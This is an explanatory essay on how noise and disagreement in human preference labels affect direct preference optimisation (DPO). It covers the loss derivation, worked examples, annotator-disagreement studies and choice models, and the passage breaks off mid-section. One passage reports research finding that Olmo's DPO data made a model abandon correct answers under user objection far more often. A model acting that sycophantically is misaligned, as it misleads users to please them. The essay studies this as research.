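# Noise in human preference labels and the suboptimality of direct preference optimisation

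## How DPO learns from a preference pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a separate network, the reward model, to score single responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). DPO needs two, the model in training and a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model.

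DPO learns what people want only from the labels on the preference pairs, so what it learns depends a good deal on where those labels come from.

### Collecting the pairs

Collecting preference pairs usually starts with a model that has had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses. The developers give this model a prompt, sample two responses and show both to an annotator, who picks the better one. They store the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Some projects ask one annotator per pair, while others ask several and store the majority's choice. Either way, the standard DPO loss receives only the order of the two responses, so it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote.

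Many pairs now have no human annotator. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that a strong model supplies the labels in most modern DPO work. One example is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) whose training data are public. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the DPO data for its Instruct version. GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses for 125,000 pairs from a pool of 23 open models, and another 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations. The remaining 125,000 pairs were labelled by model size, without comparing the responses. The chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Olmo's developers call this delta learning. The label is wrong when the smaller model gave the better answer.

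Labels made this way can carry preferences that nobody intended. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% before Olmo's DPO stage to 32% after it, although they found no overt examples of this behaviour among the pairs. The large Qwen model abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one. The rate was 35% after training on the delta-learning pairs alone, and 0.6% after training on the same pairs with chosen and rejected swapped.

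### From a choice to a probability

To learn from choices, DPO needs an assumption about how they arise. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward *r(x, y)*, a number for how good it is, and the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

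Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses are equally good, an annotator picks each with probability 50%. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability of picking the better response to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. The probability never reaches 100%, so under this model annotators will sometimes pick the worse response even when nothing has gone wrong. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

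### The loss in four steps

RLHF and DPO begin with the same objective. Write π for the policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses) and π_ref for the reference model. The aim is high reward without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for this difference.

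This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the expected value of log(π/π_ref), and after dividing by β one can fold the reward into the same logarithm. Maximising the objective then amounts to minimising the divergence between π and a reweighted reference, in which each response's probability has been multiplied by exp(r/β). A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is the reweighted reference itself:

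$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose the reference model can give only two responses, A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%, and B's reward is higher by 1. The best policy gives B a probability of 64% when β = 1 and more than 99.9% when β = 0.1. The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. For a real language model, it is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute.

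DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right, computed with the model being trained, is the implicit reward. It is positive when that model assigns the response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it assigns a lower one.

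What remains is to substitute this expression into Bradley–Terry. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Put the trainable model π_θ in place of π*, take the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice, and average over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

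Here *y_c* is the chosen response, *y_r* is the rejected one, and *m* is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The computation takes four lines of code in Lambert's lecture. The algebra is exact, but it depends on the assumptions that one reward function underlies all the labels and that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

### The gradient, and one pair worked through

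Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, which works out as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right]$$

The gradient of the log-ratio points towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's contribution to the update. It equals the probability of the opposite label under the implicit rewards. The weight is close to 0 when the margin is large and positive, meaning the model already ranks the pair as labelled, and approaches 1 when the margin is strongly negative.

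In an invented example, the prompt contains a calendar entry for noon and asks when the meeting is. The chosen response is "The meeting starts at noon today" and the rejected one is "The meeting starts at nine today". The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −8 and the rejected one −7, so it slightly favours the wrong answer. After some training, the policy gives them −6 and −10. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 × (−6 + 8) = 0.2 for the chosen response and 0.1 × (−10 + 7) = −0.3 for the rejected one, so the margin is 0.5.

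| State of the invented pair | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −8 | −7 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| After some training | −6 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Same trained model, labels swapped | −10 | −6 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

Before training, the weight is exactly one half, even though the reference model prefers the wrong answer. Every pair in the dataset starts at this weight because the margin measures change from the reference model, and the model has not changed yet. The last row shows that once the model orders a pair correctly, a swapped label on that pair gets more weight than a correct one would, which is why wrong labels are a problem for DPO.

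The loss depends only on the margin, which can grow even when the chosen response becomes less probable. Suppose training had lowered the log-probability of the chosen response to −10 and that of the rejected one to −16. The margin would be 0.7 and the loss 0.403, lower than the trained model's loss in the table, but the correct answer would be about seven times less probable than before training. This is called likelihood displacement, and Lambert lists it as a subtle risk of DPO.

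In a dataset with one label per pair, each pair's loss also has no minimum, because it keeps falling as *m* grows, although ever more slowly. If the same pair appeared many times with 70% of the labels one way and 30% the other, the loss would have a minimum at a margin of about 0.85, which is the reward gap that Bradley–Terry associates with a 70% preference. Xiao and colleagues make the related argument that a separate reward model can smooth out noisy labels, whereas DPO's policy overfits the pairs it receives.

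### Edit distance

The two responses about the meeting differ in a single word. Edit distance measures this difference as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tokens into the other. Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes. They are often pieces of words, but in this example we can count each word as one token and ignore capital letters.

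Changing "the meeting starts at noon today" to "the meeting starts at nine today" takes one word substitution, so the edit distance is 1, and dividing by the six words in the sentence gives a normalised distance of about 0.17. Changing the original to "today the meeting starts at noon" takes two edits, deleting "today" at the end and inserting it at the front, so the normalised distance is 0.33. The second pair has the larger distance even though its sentences mean the same thing, while the first pair contains a factual error. Edit distance measures overlap in wording, which is at best a rough guide to how much the choice matters.

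### Three things called noise

Researchers use "noise" to mean an annotator's mistake, a near tie between the responses, or a stable difference in taste. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) similarly divides the work on data quality into noise, distinguishability and heterogeneity.

A slip is a mistake the annotator would probably correct on a second, more careful look, such as clicking the wrong button or overlooking that "nine" contradicts the calendar. Adding annotators helps if their mistakes are independent. If each person errs on 20% of pairs, a majority vote of three is wrong on about 10%.

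When two responses are nearly tied, choosing either one is hardly a mistake. Most readers would have little preference between "the meeting starts at noon today" and "today the meeting starts at noon", and the same reader might answer differently on another day. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this by predicting that, with a reward gap of 0.2, people choose the slightly worse response 45% of the time. However, it has no outcome for "equally good". Liu and colleagues mention two variants, DPO-RK and DPO-R, that build ties into the loss.

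Annotators also disagree because their tastes differ. One reader wants a two-line answer and another wants the full explanation, and both would make the same choice again next week. Asking more people measures the split more precisely but doesn't reduce it, and a majority vote removes the minority's preferences from the data. Conventional DPO assumes that annotators share one set of preferences, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, skews the model towards the majority.

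It can be impossible to tell from the labels alone why annotators disagree. If 60% of them choose response A, they may all find the two responses nearly equal, or six in ten may firmly prefer A while four in ten firmly prefer B. A could also be clearly better, with annotators careless enough to choose B 40% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all three cases give a reward gap of about 0.4. Showing the same people the pair again would help distinguish firm preferences from random choices, because people with firm preferences would tend to choose the same response again, but a dataset with one label per pair has no repeat labels to compare.

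Label noise, in the strict sense, means labels that differ from the preference the training is meant to capture, so even frequent disagreement between annotators is only indirect evidence of it. Disagreement can come from a mistake, which is always noise, or from a difference of taste, which can count as noise only after the developers have decided whose preference the model should follow.

### Where DPO is still in use

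Among open models, DPO is now used mainly as a middle stage of training. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 with DPO and then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept that order for a model that writes out its reasoning, and tested whether the DPO stage helps. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.1 after SFT. Adding only DPO gave 72.7, adding only RLVR gave 71.9, and adding DPO followed by RLVR gave 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small gap between DPO alone and RLVR alone is weak evidence that either is better.

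For the successor, Olmo 3.1 Think, the team kept the earlier stages unchanged and extended the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 steps to 2,300. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat responses, DPO had raised the score from 69.1 to 78.6. The original reinforcement learning run lowered it to 74.2, and the longer run returned it to 69.1.

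Lambert's lecture lists other 2025 models that use DPO: SmolLM 3; Liquid AI's LFM2, which applies a length-normalised form of DPO before RLVR; and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which combines DPO with a second loss. Lambert helped to build Olmo 3, but he still describes DPO as "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model".

The strongest open-weight models now mostly use other methods instead of DPO. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026), Timbers, a colleague of Lambert's from the Olmo team, says that DPO started to disappear from the leading recipes with DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), which made large-scale reinforcement learning central. GLM-5 (February 2026) follows SFT with separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general use. MiMo Flash v2, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, all from 2026, use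 reinforcement learning to train a set of specialist models, then train one general model to match the specialists' output probabilities on text that the general model has written. The Nemotron 3 family thus includes models trained with and without DPO, released within about six months of each other.

Some caution is due because Lambert says the written summary of these recipes began as slides made with AI assistance, and because closed laboratories publish too little for outsiders to check whether they have also dropped DPO. The newer recipes still use preference data. Timbers says the preferences now enter through the reward in the reinforcement learning stage, for example through a reward model, and a reward model trained on unreliable labels has its own problems.

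## How often annotators disagree, and what in a pair predicts it

A dataset with one label per pair doesn't show how many people would have picked the other response. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used the individual annotations behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The datasets' creators had until then released only the combined labels.

### How often people disagree

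MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared the responses in each pair and either called a tie or marked one as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each, who scored every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

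A pair counts as diverging when its annotators disagree about which response is better, unless every annotator had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge.

Both figures measure how often pairs diverge, not how often annotators err. One dissenter out of four is enough to make a pair diverge, so the share grows with the number of annotators. If there were no ties and every disagreement came from an independent slip, four annotators who each erred on 12% of pairs would disagree on about 40% of them. The definition also leaves out pairs where opinions were split but weak, mostly near ties, and counting them would raise both figures.

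Weighted kappa is a measure that doesn't depend on how many people saw each pair. It compares annotators two at a time and corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here *O* is how often one annotator gives label *i* while another gives label *j*, and *E* is how often that would happen if the two labelled independently. Because the distance is squared, a disagreement between "A is significantly better" and "B is significantly better" counts far more than one between "A is slightly better" and "tie". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. MultiPref has a kappa of 0.268, so its squared disagreement is 73% of what annotators labelling independently would produce. HelpSteer2 has a kappa of 0.389.

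Many of these disagreements involve strong preferences on both sides. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. These pairs make up 28% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 63% of those in HelpSteer2. The shares may differ because MultiPref's annotators stated how strong their preferences were, while HelpSteer2's only gave scores.

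Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that annotators agreed about as much when comparing two responses directly as when scoring each separately, although direct comparison has a reputation for producing cleaner data. The study used 720 pairs from Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course. Two of them labelled each pair in both formats, at different times and in a different order. When comparing, they could choose either response or neither. The two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and chose opposite responses on 19%. Two people choosing at random with this sample's overall frequencies would match on 36%. Preferences inferred from separate scores matched on 54% of pairs and were opposite on 14%. The weighted kappas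 were 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for scores.

In the same experiment, the pairs that annotators disagreed on in one format were often not the pairs they disagreed on in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous when its two annotators' scores were three or more points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous pairs in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same pairs. The size of the disagreement in one format had a correlation of just 0.2 with its size in the other. Individual annotators expressed the same preference in both formats on only 60% of pairs. Some of the mismatch would arise even if the format made no difference, because two labels per pair measure disagreement only very roughly. But if changing the question changes which pairs the same people disagree on, features of the text can't account for all of the disagreement.

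Even experts who read carefully often disagree about long texts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, to rank long research reports that different AI systems had written in answer to the same question. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed 55% of the time, with ties allowed. Hwang and colleagues also collected agreement rates from similar benchmarks, which were about 68% for two and 84% for another. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and annotators, so the spread is hard to interpret.

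### Why people disagree

To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. They agreed moderately on the codes (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

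| Cause | What the annotators split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | Whether a mistake is there and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
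| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to decline a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether answering would do harm | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from annotator error. By their count, more than 75% of disagreements involve things like verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. In one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model describes itself as a server, and in the other it agrees to play along and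 prints a command prompt. It's hard to call a preference for either response a mistake in these cases.

The conclusion is plausible, but the method favours it. None of the ten categories covers annotators who misread a response or clicked the wrong button ("errors" refers to mistakes in the responses). The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, so a pair whose responses differ in length may count as a dispute about verbosity even if one annotator wasn't paying attention. Their definition of divergence also excluded pairs about which nobody felt strongly, where near ties would show up. The coding does show that a reasonable person could have chosen either response in most of the diverging pairs.

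Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, counted how many of eight reward models agreed with each label in Anthropic-HH. All eight had high scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

| Reward models agreeing with the label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
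| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

On about a quarter of the pairs, fewer than half of the reward models agreed with the label. Those labels are not necessarily wrong, because reward models also learn from preference data and can share a bias that makes most of them disagree with a correct label. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three new annotators judge 40 pairs from each of the four groups, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The new annotators agreed with the original labels more often in the groups where more reward models did, so the committee's votes are some evidence of whether a label is reliable.

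Clear labelling mistakes appeared mainly where all eight models opposed the label. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a large bed and some toys. Among the pairs in this group where the new annotators also overruled the label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to mislabelling. That figure covers only pairs whose labels already looked wrong, from a sample of 40. Even if it held for the whole group, these mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset, though other groups may contain more.

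By contrast, mislabelling accounted for only 2% of the pairs that divided the three new annotators. In 37% the annotators applied the same criterion with different thresholds, in 29% they used different criteria, and in 28% the question was a matter of taste, such as a request for travel recommendations. These findings fit the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues and extend it. Later readers agree in rejecting an obviously mistaken label, so a mislabelled pair can cause little disagreement. Pairs that split readers mostly have no obvious right answer, and removing them from a dataset would leave many of the actual mistakes in place.

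Another problem with the harmless half of Anthropic-HH is that both responses are often bad. The new annotators judged both responses bad in a large share of the harmless pairs in the middle two groups. The original annotators did not have that option and had to choose one. The standard DPO loss then pushes the model towards a bad response because an annotator chose it over another bad one.

### The same person, asked twice

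In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for people who had judged the same or nearly the same thing twice. Both contain ratings rather than comparisons. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one annotator had rated two near-identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the ratings were at least 15 points apart. Among these were 44 cases where the prompt, response and model were exactly the same, so nothing in the text could explain the change. The ratings in those 44 cases differed by an average of 35 points. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

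They sorted the 44 cases by what seemed to lie behind the change:

- In 57% they saw what survey researchers call a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion to report. The greeting is an example.
- In 32% they saw a constructed preference, one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points one time and 54 another. The reply can come across as balanced or as evasive.
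- In 9% the annotator seemed to have misunderstood the task or read carelessly.
- In the one remaining case, they saw a real but unsettled opinion.

These are shares of the inconsistent cases only. The researchers separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences by judging whether the content gives anyone a reason to care, so that split is more open to dispute than the inconsistency found in the repeated judgements.

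The wording of a request can also affect how an annotator rates it. Three of the prompt pairs in PluriHarms ask for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of cases an annotator's two ratings for such a pair were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rephrased version of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that these inconsistencies are skewed in one direction, so adding more annotators would not average them out. More consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence of a bias towards permissiveness. Part of the pattern could be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little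 room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

AI labellers make disagreement less visible without resolving it. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with each other more than people did, which they read as a possible sign of shared bias. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the same pairs as human annotators and measured how often it picked a winner. On MultiPref, it picked one for 73% of the pairs on which people agreed, 74% of those on which they diverged, and 43% of those that most people had called a tie. The model can often recognise a tie, but its choice of a winner doesn't show whether people were divided. A dataset labelled by one model can therefore look very consistent even though it records only one side of many disagreements.

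### Quality gap

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, disagreement should be most common when the gap in quality is small.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the predicted rewards of two responses identifies divisive pairs, meaning those with strongly opposed preferences. They trained reward models on each dataset and measured how well the gap worked by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-divisive one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Every model that gave each response a single reward scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so a small gap was, if anything, a slight sign that people did not strongly disagree.

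A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores predicted a mean gap of 1.57 points for pairs where annotators agreed on the better response and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. For pairs with strongly opposed preferences, it predicted 1.34, which is closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties. This suggests that each response in these pairs is a good answer for some readers and a poor one for others, rather than the two being similar in quality. A single score per response cannot express that difference between readers.

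Models that predict a distribution of rewards did better. The best model on HelpSteer2 estimated how likely each response was to receive a score of 1 or 5, and reached an AUROC of 0.65. The best on MultiPref reached 0.62. This modest success matters for the DPO variants that try to estimate a separate flip probability for each pair.

The quality gap may still matter. The reward models picked the response that annotators preferred only about two thirds of the time, so their predicted gap is a poor measure of the real one. In addition, the test concerned strong disagreement, whereas a small gap should mainly produce weak disagreement. A dataset can contain both near ties that people decide at random and large differences that they decide by taste.

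### Length and format

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both columns of the taxonomy, and format comes second in HelpSteer2. People tend to favour longer responses on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. When two responses differ greatly in length, annotators can therefore hold firm, opposite preferences rather than hesitate between them. The same can happen when one response is full of headings and bullet points and the other is in plain paragraphs.

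However, the coding covers only pairs on which annotators disagreed. To tell whether length predicts disagreement, we also need to know how often responses differ in length when annotators agree. If verbosity stood out in 40% of both groups, it would not predict disagreement. The codes also record human judgements about what caused each disagreement, rather than counts of words or headings. Length and format are therefore good candidates for predictors, but the codes don't show how strongly either one predicts disagreement.

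### Why similarity can push agreement either way

Shared text between two responses can make annotators disagree more or less. Responses that share most of their text tend to be close in quality because they have less room to differ, and this should increase disagreement. But a small difference between otherwise identical texts can also be very easy to judge, such as an arithmetic slip in one of two matching solutions. Two good essays with nothing in common are harder to compare, because the reader has to weigh structure, style and evidence against one another.

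Economists have a model of choice that allows for both effects. He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, study choices whose probability depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance between the options:

$$P(a \succ b) = F\!\left(\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{d(a,b)}\right)$$

In this formula, *u* is how good an option is, *d* is how different the options are, and *F* turns the ratio into a probability. In a separate manuscript, He and Natenzon (2023) credit the formula to Halff (1976). If *d* is the same for every pair and *F* is the logistic function, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

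If *F* is the cumulative normal distribution, a utility gap of 0.5 and a distance of 1 give a ratio of 0.5, and 69% of people choose the better response. If the distance falls to 0.25 and the gap stays the same, the ratio rises to 2 and 98% choose it. The probability that two people make the same choice is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that one person chooses the better response. It rises from 57% to 96%. The table works through four invented pairs.

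| Invented pair | Utility gap | Distance | Choose the better response | Two people match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated essays | 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 57% |
| Same solution, one with an arithmetic error | 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% | 96% |
| Same text, one with a somewhat clearer paragraph | 0.125 | 0.25 | 69% | 57% |
| Same text, a few synonyms swapped | 0.05 | 0.25 | 58% | 51% |

The last three pairs are equally similar, but agreement on them ranges from near certainty to chance. The effect of similarity depends on whether the quality gap shrinks faster or more slowly than the distance. If both shrink in proportion, as in the pair with the clearer paragraph, similarity makes no difference.

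A correlation between judgements is one way to see where the distance comes from. Suppose a reader's opinion of each response has some randomness with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the two opinions. With normally distributed randomness, the distance is the standard deviation of the difference:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}$$

A reader who dislikes the tone of a shared passage dislikes it in both responses, so the dislike cancels out of the comparison. If opinions of each response have a variance of 0.5, the distance between the responses is 1 when those opinions are uncorrelated and 0.25 when their correlation is about 0.94.

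Zhang and colleagues allowed the two responses' rewards to be correlated in one of their distributional reward models, reasoning that people judge similar responses similarly. They set the correlation, ρ, from the share of annotators who called a tie, not from any measure of the text. On MultiPref, the model identified divisive pairs better than an earlier one with independent rewards (AUROC 0.62 against 0.55), but on HelpSteer2 it was barely better (0.58 against 0.57). They also changed the training loss, so the gain may have little to do with correlation.

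Bradley–Terry can't represent these effects. Suppose A is a good essay, B is an unrelated essay of the same quality, and C is a copy of A with one arithmetic error. Readers split evenly between A and B, and 98% prefer A to C. Bradley–Terry then gives A and B the same reward, so it predicts that 98% also prefer B to C. With the distances above, only 69% do, because B and C also differ in many other ways that affect readers' choices.

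The general property here is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if at least half of people prefer B to A and at least half prefer A to C, the preference for B over C is at least as strong as the stronger of those two. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) cites a 1969 proof by Tversky and Russo that this is equivalent to a form of independence from irrelevant alternatives. For pairs, this means that whether A or C does better against a third response can't depend on what that response is. He and Natenzon's model requires only moderate transitivity, where the preference for B over C must be at least about as strong as the weaker of the other two preferences. In the example the weaker one is 50%, so 69% is allowed.

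The difference carries over to DPO because its loss uses Bradley–Terry. If Bradley–Terry were fitted separately to many labels for each pair, it would give a reward gap of about 3.8 for the 98% preference and about 0.8 for the 69% preference. The underlying difference in quality is the same in both pairs, so the first gap is larger only because that pair is easier to compare.

Experiments support the idea that similar options are easier to compare, although the options tested were not texts. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, assume that shared features make options easier to compare when the difference in value stays fixed. From this they derive measures of complexity for choices between goods with several attributes, between lotteries and between payments at different times. These measures predicted people's errors and inconsistent choices in experimental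 data. The 55% agreement among experts on long research reports, which had little wording in common, is also consistent with the idea, but it is weak evidence because nobody had the same experts compare lightly edited versions of one report.

Annotators also have to notice the difference between two responses. One wrong word stands out in a short sentence, as in the pair about the meeting at noon or nine, but a similar slip in line 40 of a proof may go unseen. The two proofs then look identical, and the annotator picks one at random. Zhang and colleagues list errors as a source of disagreement partly because they can be hard to detect. When a decisive error is all that separates two near-identical responses, the labels could therefore be very reliable if the text is short or the annotator checks every step, and very unreliable otherwise.

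### What edit distance can measure

All this concerns how different two responses seem to a reader. Edit distance counts changed tokens, and it can be a poor measure of that difference. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to summarise an encyclopedia article on hot dogs as a haiku, repeated the request, and then asked for a single short sentence instead. Most readers would group the two haiku together, but the first haiku is 16 edits from the sentence and 17 from the other haiku. It is still closer to the sentence after dividing by length, at 0.76 against 0.85.

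Edit distance is usually uninformative for preference pairs whose two responses were sampled independently. Such responses share few words in the same order, so nearly every token counts as a change, and the small differences in the total from one pair to another reflect chance and length.

In a larger test, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues simulated users with particular writing preferences, gave a model different subsets of those preferences, and checked whether having more of the right ones made its texts closer to the user's own. A good distance measure should fall steadily as the preferences improve, giving a correlation near −1. In their main setting, the correlation was −0.12 for edit distance, or −0.30 when normalised by length. For a language model's ratings of how well the text followed each preference, where higher is better, it was 0.76.

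In an older version of the task, edit distance had a correlation of −0.44 when the simulated user edited the model's draft, but only −0.17 when the user wrote a separate text. So it is more informative for pairs in which one response is an edited copy of the other, such as a solution and the same solution with one step corrected. Even for those pairs, it cannot distinguish a harmless synonym from a wrong number.

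Measuring similarity in meaning fixes some of this. BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representation of their words, gave the two haiku the highest score, 0.27, against 0.20 and 0.10 for the other combinations. But closeness in meaning has the same ambiguity as closeness in wording. "The meeting starts at noon today" and "the meeting starts at nine today" share a topic and most of their content, but only one is right. The prompts about the reactor were also close in meaning, and one annotator still rated them 100 points apart.

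The evidence on edit distance and annotator disagreement is indirect. It suggests that agreement on near-identical pairs is high when they have one visible, decisive difference and low when they differ only in phrasing. It gives no reason to expect edit distance to predict disagreement well for pairs with little text in common. One could test this directly with the individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by computing the edit distance of every pair and checking whether it predicts disagreement among pairs with a similar quality gap, separately for edited copies and independent responses. This would test only the reliability of the labels, and a small edit distance can cause trouble in DPO training even when every label is correct.

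## What flipped labels do to DPO

When a pair's labels are flipped, DPO makes the worse response more probable relative to the better one. This may do little harm if the model also trains on many similar pairs with correct labels. The effect is easiest to work out when every pair has unlimited labels.

### With unlimited data

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability *p*, and each label then has a chance ε of flipping, whatever the pair contains. A recorded label can favour A in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. Adding the two probabilities gives the preference that appears in the data:

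$$P_{\text{observed}} = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon = p + (1-2p)\,\varepsilon$$

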